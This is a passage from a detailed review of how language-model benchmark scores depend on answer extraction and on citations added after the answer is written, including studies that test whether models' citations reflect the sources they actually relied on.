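| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
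| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 |

Parsing raised the scores of nine of the 15 models and left five unchanged. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.1, although Sánchez and colleagues write that parsing never lowers a score. Parsing also moved Gemini above GPT 5.6 Sol. The organizers sent the two best frontier models to the olympiad's human jury, so without parsing, GPT 5.6 Sol would have gone instead of Gemini.

The jury gave Claude 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal, and Gemini 60.5. Both marks are about 4 points above the parsed scores and much further above the raw scores, which suggests that parsing restored credit the models had earned. The comparison is rough because the jury also marked explanations and gave harder problems more weight. For the weaker systems it marked, the jury's scores were 12 to 14 points below the automatic ones. The jury did not check the reversal between Gemini and GPT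 5.6 Sol, and with only 14 tasks in the set, a gap of 4 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

The organizers also ran a competition for small systems, in which two entries used scripts identical except for whitespace but scored 19.79 and 16.73. So someone who tested a parser by rerunning the model could gain or lose 3 points by chance. The winning entry scored 19.79, more than double the 9.40 that the organizers' baseline scored with the same model. But that team had also changed how the model generated text, so better parsing explains only part of the gain.

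### Checking extractors against human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extractors with human readers on the output of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four annotators read 1,000 responses to multiple-choice questions and recorded the answer option given in each, or that there was no valid choice. The study measured each extractor's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

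| Extractor | Prompt fixes the answer format | Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 97.9 | 84.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| Another human reader | 98.7 | 97.0 |

xFinder is a family of language models trained to extract answers. *xFinder* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives its smallest model an extraction accuracy of 93.42%, compared with 74.38% for the best existing evaluation framework based on text patterns. Molfese and colleagues found a smaller advantage, and both kinds of extractor got worse when models reasoned at length.

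The choice of extractor can change the conclusion of an experiment. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam, step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over a fixed answer format (60.3% against 58.0%) when xFinder extracted the answers. When text patterns extracted answers from the same responses, the scores were almost equal, at 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses.

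Extractors based on language models can also give undeserved credit. Molfese and colleagues wrote ambiguous responses that chose no option. In one version of this test on MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model still picked an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those picks were right. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the extractor was apparently answering the question itself. About 40 of every 100 of these responses would have been marked correct.

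Contradictory responses caused similar trouble. The study included 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option while the last line named another. The annotation rules counted these as invalid, but the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them. An evaluator could reasonably accept the last line as the answer, and then most of the responses xFinder failed to flag would not be errors. The scoring rule needs to specify whether the last line counts, because that determines which responses earn credit.

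Model-based extractors have done better in other checks, which used responses that weren't designed to mislead them. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, human annotators judged parsers built on a Qwen3 model to be 95–99% accurate, depending on the task. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports 98–99% accuracy for its extractor on a sample of 100 responses. GPT-4o checked the sample for extraction errors, and a person then reviewed the five responses it flagged and ten others. The review found one clear error, in which the model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. Since no person checked the other 85 responses, the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

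### Asking the model for its answer again

An evaluator can avoid most extraction rules by asking the model to restate its answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Answer Regeneration. A program sends the original question and the model's full response back to the model, followed by the word "Answer:". The model then replies briefly without further reasoning, or the program picks the option the model gives the highest probability.

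Jo and colleagues did this work because model rankings depended heavily on the extraction rule. They tested five reasoning models on MMLU, the original version of the exam above. With a rule that matched a few exact phrases, Qwen3-8B ranked above the 32B and 14B versions. With a broader rule that included phrases such as "X is the answer", the 14B version ranked first and the 8B version last.

Answer Regeneration scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher on MMLU than the best extraction rule for each model. People read 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the regenerated answer far more often. On GSM8K, Answer Regeneration did best for four of the five models, but a phrase rule scored higher for Qwen3-8B, at 91.9% against 91.1%.

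Jo and colleagues also cite as support for the method that larger Qwen3 models now ranked above smaller ones. This seems like weak evidence, since expecting larger models to score higher doesn't help determine what answer a particular response contains.

Answer Regeneration leaves the first response unchanged but scores new text from a second model call, in which the model may solve part of the problem. In 2.8–6.8% of the responses, the model reached the 4,096-token limit before it finished reasoning. It can still choose an option in the second call, even if it never settled on one in the first.

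The choice of model for the second call appears to affect the score. Jo and colleagues tested this on responses from R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The responses scored 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B restated its own answers, 67.5% when the much smaller Gemma 3 1B restated them, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B may have read the responses more accurately, or it may have corrected some of them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both calls, which keeps another model's ability out of the score, although the score still measures a system that makes two calls.

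Language models can be far less reliable as graders. In the same study, five models graded the same set of Qwen3-32B's answers to trivia questions, and its measured accuracy ranged from 3.1% to 93.9%. Human reviewers found that the grader that gave the lowest score rejected many correct answers, while the one that gave the highest was biased toward accepting answers.

### Format and reasoning in training gains

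Rescoring can also help to show how much of a gain from training comes from better formatting and how much from better reasoning. The evaluator scores the model's answers from before and after training with both a strict parser and a relaxed one. At each stage, the gap between the two scores is the accuracy lost to formatting. Any gain that remains under the relaxed parser comes from something other than formatting.

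Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained small models in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Copies of a model debated each problem, and training then rewarded the reasoning behind the majority's answer. They scored the same answers with a strict parser, which accepted only boxed answers, and a relaxed one, which also accepted phrases such as "The answer is A".

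The largest effect was on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After training, the strict score of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters rose from 3.8% to 63.4%, and its relaxed score rose from 42.6% to 64.0%. The points lost to formatting, which are the gap between the two scores, fell from 38.8 to 0.6. Formatting therefore accounted for 38.2 points of the 59.6-point strict gain, and the rise in the relaxed score accounted for the other 21.4. The table applies the same calculation to all six results that the study breaks down this way.

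| Model | Benchmark | Strict gain | From formatting | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | CommonsenseQA | 59.6 | 38.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2B | GPQA | 16.3 | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2B | MathQA | 21.4 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3B | CommonsenseQA | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3B | GPQA | 10.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3B | MathQA | 17.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from better problem-solving. This fits the results on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and MathQA, a set of math word problems, where formatting accounts for less than half of the gain. But on CommonsenseQA, formatting accounts for slightly more than half of Llama's gain and almost two thirds of Qwen's.

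The remaining gain may not all come from better reasoning. The models had only 256 tokens per response, and a response cut off at that limit may contain no answer for either parser to find. Training made responses shorter, so more of them reached an answer. On GPQA, Qwen's relaxed score rose from 6.6% to 18.3%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many responses therefore probably still had no usable answer, and the 11.7-point gain may largely reflect answering more often.

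The relaxed parser also has to work on the model's answers both before and after training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* gives an example from CRISP, a method that trains a model to reason more briefly. CRISP cut Qwen3-8B's typical response on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. It also led the model to use simpler notation and write more "Answer:" lines. Measured accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the scorer that read only those lines, but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify.

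Neither change is strong evidence about the model's mathematical ability. With its default settings, Math-Verify missed some unboxed answers on an "Answer:" line, such as names and option letters. CRISP's developers added a second pass to catch them, which raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the original model's by at most 0.7. With both passes, the 8B model lost less than 1 point in training, and by the same calculation the 14B model gained between 1 and 2 points. The developers designed this scorer after seeing their method lose points, and the second pass can only mark more answers correct, so checking the newly credited answers by hand would make the result more convincing.

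### Corrected measurement or false difference

These experiments support two interpretations of a score that rises under a better parser. The first is that the parser corrects the measurement by restoring credit for correct answers. This fits most of the evidence above, including the rejected answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the jury's marks in the linguistics contest. The second is that the parser makes models appear to differ when they don't, because only one of them benefited from it.

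The Qwen3 results show how large such a false difference can be. Suppose the developer of the 8B model compares its Math-Verify score on MATH-500, 96.35%, with a published score of 71.73% for the 14B model, which came from the scorer that compared texts. Both scores would be reported correctly, but comparing them would make the 8B model appear to lead by 24.6 points. When Math-Verify scores both models, the 8B model leads by 1.8 points.

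Using one parser for every model removes this error, but comparisons are still distorted if the parser fails more often on some models than on others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates for one set of text patterns across many models. On MMLU-Pro, the patterns found no answer in 47.4% of responses from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 6.0% from the 70-billion-parameter one, and 1.3% from the largest Gemma 3 model. Some of these responses would have been wrong anyway, but a comparison based on these patterns partly measures formatting.

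The choice of extraction rule can change small gaps between methods even when the failure rates are similar. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of compressing the data that a model stores while it generates text. On 1,119 test problems, a strict rule found no answer in 266, 227 and 256 responses for the three methods. A flexible rule failed on one response in total, and the relative gap between the methods depended on the rule. The plan for this analysis was written after the strict failures were known but before anyone had computed the flexible scores, which left less room to choose a favorable result.

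A strict parser is still the right choice when format is part of the task. Software that reads a model's output may fail on a missing box, just as a benchmark's parser does, and Samanta and colleagues defend strict scoring partly for this reason. A relaxed parser would then hide a real weakness, unless the deployed system uses the same parser.

When a benchmark isn't meant to test format, an evaluator can decline to report gains that extraction might explain. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, found that some models seemed to improve when their outputs became shorter. But the extractor also worked better on short outputs. For one Gemma model, the share of responses with a readable answer rose by 38.7 points. The study therefore doesn't report accuracy gains where the extractor could read less than 95% of the uncompressed answers, which excludes 45 of its 80 combinations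 of model, dataset and setting. Even at 95%, accuracy could falsely appear to rise by up to 5 points if all the unread answers were right.

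## Experiments that add or correct citations after the answer is written

Citation post-processing adds new material to the model's output, whereas an answer extractor can only select from what the model wrote. The cleanest tests keep the answer's wording fixed, change only the citation markers, and score both versions.

### How a citation patch works

Most citation patches follow the same steps:

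1. Split the answer into statements. These may be sentences, the stretches of text between the model's own citations, or single facts within a sentence.
2. Rank the retrieved passages by how well each one matches the statement.
3. Test whether the best match is good enough to cite. Some patches skip this step and always cite the top passage.
4. Attach the chosen citations, and replace or remove any that the model wrote.
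5. Return the answer with its wording unchanged.

The variants differ mainly in how they match a statement to a passage. Some compare keywords or meaning (semantic matching), and others use an entailment model to judge whether the passage supports the statement. A small language model can also read the statement and the passages and return the number of the matching passage.

Some methods with similar aims have the model write again, so they are not patches. In *VeriCite* (2025), a program checks statements and their citations, and the model then combines them into a new answer. *FineRef* (2026) describes a way to train a model to find and correct its own citation errors. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how search agents cite, a program sends any answer without a valid citation back to the model for repair. In the scaled-up runs, none of the GPT models' answers needed this repair, but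 121 of Grok's 219 answers did.

### Answers from memory and answers from passages

In an early test of post-hoc citation, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from ASQA without seeing any passages, then used a program to cite the closest retrieved passage for each statement. Citation recall and precision were poor, both at 26.7%. When ChatGPT instead read five passages and cited them as it wrote, recall was 73.6% and precision 72.5%. The share of correct short answers hardly differed, at 38.3% without the passages and 40.4% with them.

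This comparison changed two things at once. In the post-hoc condition, the model wrote its answer from memory and added citations afterward. The retrieved passages may not have contained its claims, in which case no choice of citation among them could have supported those claims.

Reddy, Attia and colleagues (2024), in *AGRAME*, separated the two. Their method, PropCite, divides each sentence into single facts and uses each fact to rank the passages that the model had already read. They compared PropCite's citations with the ones the models wrote themselves. These are the ALCE scores on ASQA with five passages:

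| Model | Precision, own citations | Precision, PropCite | Recall, own citations | Recall, PropCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 4B | 26.9 | 48.9 | 21.3 | 54.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 67.9 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 71.4 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 71.5 |

PropCite more than doubled the recall of the weakest model. If the entailment model was accurate, at least a third of the weakest model's sentences had support in passages it had failed to cite. PropCite added little for the two Self-RAG models, whose developers had trained them to cite. Reddy and colleagues reused answers that those developers had already generated, so this part of the experiment tested PropCite on frozen outputs. The test also avoids the circularity described earlier, because a ranking model chose the citations and a separate entailment model, TRUE, scored them.

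A developer can also trade precision against recall. When PropCite cited a passage only if its score was clearly ahead, Mistral's precision rose from 65.7 to 69.2 and its recall fell from 74.2 to 71.1. A simpler patch that matched whole sentences and always cited the top two passages had a recall of 72.6 but a precision of 51.2.

Replacing a model's citations by a cruder method can make them worse. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, stripped the citations from two models' answers and added new ones wherever a statement and a passage shared enough wording. This helped Llama 2 7B, which cited badly, but lowered both recall and precision for Llama 3 8B.

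### Refined citations under two metrics

For their main method, Generate-then-Refine, Qian and colleagues trained a second model, a version of Mistral 7B, to read each statement and output only the numbers of the passages it should cite. This refiner can keep, add or remove citations but cannot change the wording, so the method isolates the effect of changing citations well.

They scored the results with ALCE's measures and with two looser measures of their own. The table gives the ASQA results as F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall. The GLM-4 row is for a version that Qian and colleagues had trained to cite, while the other models only had examples in the prompt.

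| Model | ALCE, before | ALCE, after | Gain | Looser, before | Looser, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 54.8 | 2.6 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.8 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 68.0 | 77.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.2 | 66.0 | 8.8 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4 9B, trained | 49.8 | 68.9 | 19.1 | 51.5 | 77.4 | 25.9 |

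The refiner raised every model's score under both metrics, but under the looser metric the gain was more than three times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 14 times as large for Llama 3.

One reason is that Qian and colleagues changed citation recall to exempt statements that need no source, such as common knowledge. Their rule skips a statement if it has no citation and the retrieved passages, taken together, don't support it. A claim that the model made up also meets both conditions once the refiner removes its bad citation, so it stops counting as a failure and drops out of the average. Under ALCE, the claim counts as a failure both before and after the removal.

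For Llama 3, for example, refining lowered ALCE recall from 67.4 to 65.4 but raised the looser recall from 68.5 to 71.3. The two measures differ only in which statements they exclude, so the excluded share can be calculated from their ratio. It rose from about 2% of statements to about 8%. Some of the additional excluded statements may really need no source, but the metric doesn't distinguish them from fabrications.

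Qian and colleagues also used a looser measure of citation precision. It credits any citation that supports the statement alone or completes the support that other citations provide. This fixes a flaw in ALCE, which can mark two sources as irrelevant when both supply the same half of the evidence. But like the error in Mody's scoring code, it also gives credit when the joined citations fail the test. Reporting both metrics was good practice, because readers could not have noticed the difference from the looser one alone.

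The evaluation is also somewhat circular. To create training data, Qian and colleagues tried every combination of passages for each statement and kept those that an entailment model accepted, and they then used an entailment model for scoring too. As a check, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the citations in two models' answers. Its scores were quite different from the entailment model's, but they ranked the same citations as better. The refiner therefore probably did improve the citations, but human ratings would have been needed to establish whether the improvement was as large as the table suggests.

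Refining also seems to require training. When Qian and colleagues gave untrained models a few examples and asked them to act as the refiner, citation quality fell significantly.

### CiteFix and its human auditors

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025), a study by Amazon researchers who were building a retrieval-augmented product, used human auditors to score the corrected citations. For one of the researchers' models, called Model C, about 80% of the facts that its citations failed to support appeared in another retrieved document, so the model had cited the wrong source.

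CiteFix splits the answer into "factual points" by cutting it after each citation. If the model cited two documents for a point, CiteFix replaces them with the two that match the point best. It never changes the number of citations, so it can't help an answer that has none or inflate a score by citing everything.

Maheshwari and colleagues describe six ways to match points to documents. They tested five and ran only a small trial of the sixth, which uses the model's internal attention values. BERTScore, in the table, compares each word of the point, in context, with the words of the document. The gains are relative to Model C without a patch. 90% of factual points took no longer than the time shown.

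| Matching method | Question-level accuracy | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per factual point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | +12.7% | +12% | 0.014 |
| Keywords, plus the document's relevance to the question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| BERTScore | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| BERTScore, trained for this task | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| A language model (Model C itself) | +1.9% | +7% | 1.586 |

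The fastest methods were among the best. At these speeds, if the program handled factual points one at a time, correcting an answer with ten of them would take about 0.15 seconds with the keyword methods and about 16 seconds with the language model.

The CiteFix abstract reports a 15.46% relative improvement in "overall accuracy". Auditors gave each answer five scores: the relevance of its cited pages, of its keywords and of its facts, the share of its facts that the citations support, and its completeness. An answer counted as accurate only if all five scores were at least 0.8 and it contained at most one hallucinated fact. CiteFix leaves the wording alone, so it can change only the scores for cited pages and citation support, and it doesn't make the answers more complete or truthful.

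The test also used only 50 questions, and auditing each row of the table took two people two and a half days. Maheshwari and colleagues publish only relative figures, but many are multiples of 1/38 (7.9%, 10.5%, 15.8% and 21.1%), which would fit a baseline of 38 accurate answers out of 50. If so, the best method raised accuracy from 76% to 88%, a gain of six questions. This reconstruction is approximate because the 15.46% figure doesn't fit the pattern exactly.

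The best patch differed between models. Keywords plus relevance raised the larger Model A from 7.9% to 21% above the baseline. The same patch lowered Model B, which already cited well, from 21% to 10.5% above the baseline, apparently by replacing good citations with worse ones. If the reconstruction is right, these are changes of four or five questions, so it's hard to be confident about which patch works best for which model.

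Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that CiteFix could let a company switch to a cheaper model. Model C with the patch did better than Model A without it, and Model A costs 12 times as much and is about three times slower. That comparison is a sensible way to choose a product, but it doesn't show that Model C cites as well as Model A, because Model A did better still with a patch too.

### Comparisons of whole methods

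The experiments above change the citations on a given answer. Saxena and colleagues instead compare complete methods that cite during writing with ones that cite afterward, mostly using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They define *citation correctness* as the harmonic mean of their citation precision and recall, which depend on a reference list of sources. *Coverage* is the proportion of reference citations that appear in the response.

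On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc method reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the advanced method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing had higher correctness, at 94% compared with 75% for the post-hoc method (77% in the detailed results). But its coverage was only 27%, compared with 74% for the post-hoc method.

These gaps don't measure the effect of citing later. The method that cites while writing has the model reason step by step about retrieved evidence, whereas the post-hoc method searches repeatedly and verifies each citation. The two differ in their searches, their prompts and the answers they produce. Saxena and colleagues also tested a simpler pair that is closer to a like-for-like comparison, in which both methods used basic retrieval:

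| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterward | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Post-hoc citation still has higher coverage on all four datasets. Its large lead in correctness on ALCE shrinks to about 2 points, and its correctness is lower on the other three.

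Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues describe recall and coverage almost identically, yet the advanced post-hoc method has a recall of 32% and a coverage of 75% on ALCE. On the same dataset, the simplest post-hoc method, which uses no retrieval, scored 88% for correctness, more than double the advanced method's score, with perfect precision. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most. The way they adapted the dataset probably made the task too easy for the simplest method.

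### A higher score from missing citations

Leaving out citations can also make a system look better if the score measures only the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* introduces FullCite, a framework in which the model must follow every claim with a document number and an exact quotation. In the baseline, only the prompt specifies this format. A stricter version enforces it during generation, and a "posthoc" version repairs quotations that are slightly wrong.

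On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the baseline's answers scored 81.8, the posthoc version's 69.5 and the strict version's 63.9, where the score is the average of the F1 values for "yes" and "no". The paper treats the baseline's high score as a failure of citation coverage, because the models often answered yes or no without citing anything. The lower scores of the other two versions therefore do not necessarily show that requiring citations makes answers worse.

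That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A condition with no citations scored only 38.6, so leaving citations out doesn't raise scores by itself. The other two versions also return "Cannot answer using provided documents" after repeated format failures, and because that reply is neither yes nor no, it may account for part of their lower scores. Reporting the citation rate next to the answer score would at least show readers that the conditions differ.

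FullCite's posthoc version also does more than repair citations in a finished answer. When the answer's structure is invalid, the program lets the model write the whole answer again, up to three times. On ASQA, this version raised the match between Qwen3-8B's quotations and the reference quotations from 12.8 to 61.9, and the score for citing the right documents from 33.9 to 81.0. Repairing a quotation within the cited document can't change which document the model cited, so most of the second rise must come from newly written text.

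### Citations written for the scorer

Developers sometimes openly build a patch to raise a score. CheckThat! 2026, a research competition, asked teams to generate fact-checking articles from a claim, a verdict and a set of sources. The final score averaged citation precision, citation recall, agreement with a human-written article, and evidence coverage (the share of supplied sources that the article cites at least once).

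Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, had a Llama model write the articles and used a program to fix their citations. Some of the fixes restore credit for existing citations, such as repairing mismatched brackets and replacing file names with the web addresses used in scoring. The program also adds citations. If an article mentions a source but never cites it, the program adds a citation at the end without attaching it to a claim. It also adds a sentence listing sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". This is untrue of some of the listed documents, which the program had read and set aside because they had little to do with the claim.

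Truong and Tian state that they designed these steps to improve the automatic citation metrics, and that the steps don't check whether the sources support the text. Their system came third, with an average score of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organizers' baseline. Evidence coverage was 0.902 against 0.329, which accounts for 0.143 of the 0.156-point lead. Agreement with the human-written articles was almost the same, at 0.295 against 0.298. The patch's contribution is unknown because the baseline used a different model, every version Truong and Tian tested included the patch, and their prompt also gave the model at least one sentence from each relevant source.

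The runner-up, described in Galat and Rizoiu (2026), *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, used a template that quotes one sentence from each source, with no language model writing the article. The program checked each quotation with the scorer's judge, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and tried the next sentence from the source if the judge rejected it. On 3,372 validation examples, this raised citation precision and recall by about 3 points and left agreement with the human-written articles almost unchanged. The method exploits the same circularity as a patch that chooses citations with the scoring model, though it isn't a citation patch because it changes the text.

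When the competition's organizers rescored Galat and Rizoiu's submission after correcting the program that reads citations, its precision and recall fell from 0.389 to 0.299. That 9-point drop is much larger than the gain from choosing quotations with the judge.

A patch skews a comparison less if every system gets it. *GRASP* (2026), a study of systems that write related-work sections for research papers, converts numbered citations to author and year before scoring. It does this for the human-written reference and every competing system's output, so no system gains an advantage from the conversion alone.

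### Post-hoc citation as engineering

For someone building a product, a correct answer with the wrong source is worth fixing, and changing the citations is often the cheapest way to do it. *C²-Cite* notes that post-hoc methods work with models not trained to cite, though they add a second processing stage. *CiteFix* suggests that this stage can take hundredths of a second. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes one practical use, a program that splits each answer into claims at the citations and corrects any wrong citations.

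In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish response failure, where no source supports the answer, from citation failure, where the answer is valid but the citations are incomplete. Adding or correcting citations afterward can fix only citation failure. Their benchmark contains questions with known answers and known evidence, so they could restrict the analysis to correct answers and didn't need an entailment model to score the citations.

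When a single document was enough, models with more than 3 billion parameters cited it almost every time. Citing was harder when an answer depended on several documents. Suppose a question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names the capital, Kinshasa, and another gives the date of a coup there. A post-processing step that searches for the date will find only the second document, but a reader needs both.

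On one set of such questions, a semantic search found 70% of the needed documents, even though Buchmann and Gurevych gave it the question and the correct answer. GPT-5.2 cited 87% of them as it wrote, when its answer was correct. Across the whole benchmark, semantic search did better than the citations of Llama models and a small Qwen model, but worse than those of Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Combining the model's own citations with search scores and its internal attention values gave the best average results for all six models. Post-processing can therefore still help a model that cites well, if it uses the model's citations as evidence instead of discarding them.

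Saxena and colleagues also recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, partly because people rated it higher. Two annotators from a university library judged 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They rated 78% of the post-hoc answers as correct, compared with 69% of the answers that were cited during writing. They found citation hallucinations in 37% of the post-hoc answers and 41% of the others.

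Each side has well over a thousand ratings, so the 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the averages cover different methods on different mixes of datasets, so they have the same problem as the automatic comparison. They also include methods that don't use retrieval.

The raters counted a citation as hallucinated if its source was invented or simply missing from the reference collection, so the 37% hallucination figure is not the rate at which these systems invent sources. Because 78% and 37% add up to 115%, at least 15% of the post-hoc answers had full support from their citations and still counted as hallucinated. This overlap is possible because a source missing from the collection can still support the answer.

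In these ratings, "correct" means only that the cited evidence supports the claim. The ratings don't measure citation faithfulness or truth, so a false claim passes if its source contains the same error.

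## Tests of whether well-scored citations lead back to real support

Citation recall and precision measure whether the cited text supports a statement. A reader may also want to know whether that text traces back to an original source and whether the model relied on it. Suppose a program shortens the two passages about the Harrow Bridge to one line, "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 1,250 meters long," and the model cites that line for the length. The citation has *support* because the line states the length. It has *traceability* only if the reader can trace the line back to passage 2. It reflects *reliance* only if the model took the number from the line rather than from memory.

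An entailment model can check whether cited text supports the claims in saved outputs. Checking traceability also requires the original sources. To test whether the model that wrote the answer relied on those sources, experimenters usually change what it reads and run it again.

### Planting an answer's words in the wrong passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues devised an influential test of whether a model relied on the document it cites. They described it first in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (December 2024) and then in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). They call a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. A common way to fail the last condition is *post-rationalization*, in which the model answers from memory, then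 looks for a document that agrees.

A post-rationalized citation can look identical to a faithful one, so the test checks how an edit that shouldn't matter affects the citations. It used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

1. Command R+ answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
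2. A program copies a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Command R+ answers the question again with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. If the same phrase reappears, the program checks whether the model now cites the doctored passage for it.

When the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the program added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ then cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

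Command R+ cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the program had picked a passage from an unrelated question, 55% when the model had cited the passage for something else, and 57% (273 of 476) when the model had judged the passage relevant but had not cited it. The last result is the source of the widely quoted claim that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers.

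The 476 cases also exclude 226 in which the phrase did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues dropped these because a changed answer has no matching citation to compare. If these cases are counted as passes, the rate is 39%.

A doctored passage might contain enough information to justify the citation, so Wallat and colleagues gave the model only that passage and asked again. The model repeated the phrase in 57 of the 273 cases, compared with 111 when it was given only the passages it had originally cited. Most doctored passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim, but 111 is surprisingly low. Either many of the original citations were poor, or the model's answers change easily when its prompt does.

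### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They took four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer and planted them in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. They also added a control that edited the passages in the same way but left out the planted words.

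The citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0% of sentences on NaturalQuestions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen gave the same answer but cited that summary.

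These rates are far below 57%, but a difference in citation rules may explain much of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the original one, whereas Command R+ could cite both. The two tests also differ in the model, the choice of phrase and the treatment of changed answers.

A raw count can be badly misleading without a control. In one variant, the program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Under a loose rule that counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the "failure" rate was 79–90%. In the control, which left out the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the experiment had selected passages that the model already cited.

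Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. But the agents worked from fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

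Both planting experiments are good evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. Qwen may have learned from the Ledger article who played the Joker, then picked the citation by a separate, shallower process. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examines a model's internal computations, reports that a citation can come from a heuristic process that runs in parallel with the one producing the answer. Khan and Bhuyan note that the model may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the doctored passage did contain the words.

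### Changing the fact in every passage

A more direct test of memory is to change the fact in the passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took questions from ASQA where a number, usually a year, appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. It replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the questions again. A model that repeats the original number must have it from memory, since the prompt no longer contains it.

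| Experiment | Edit to the passages | Sign of failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Copy a cited phrase into a relevant, uncited passage | Model cites that passage for the phrase | 57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Copy four words of the answer into an uncited passage | Model cites that passage for the sentence | 3–15% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Replace a number everywhere with a false one | Model repeats the original number | 1–16% |

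Abbas and colleagues found the lowest rate, 1.2%, in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The rate was 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about where the number came from by checking whether an answer had a citation.

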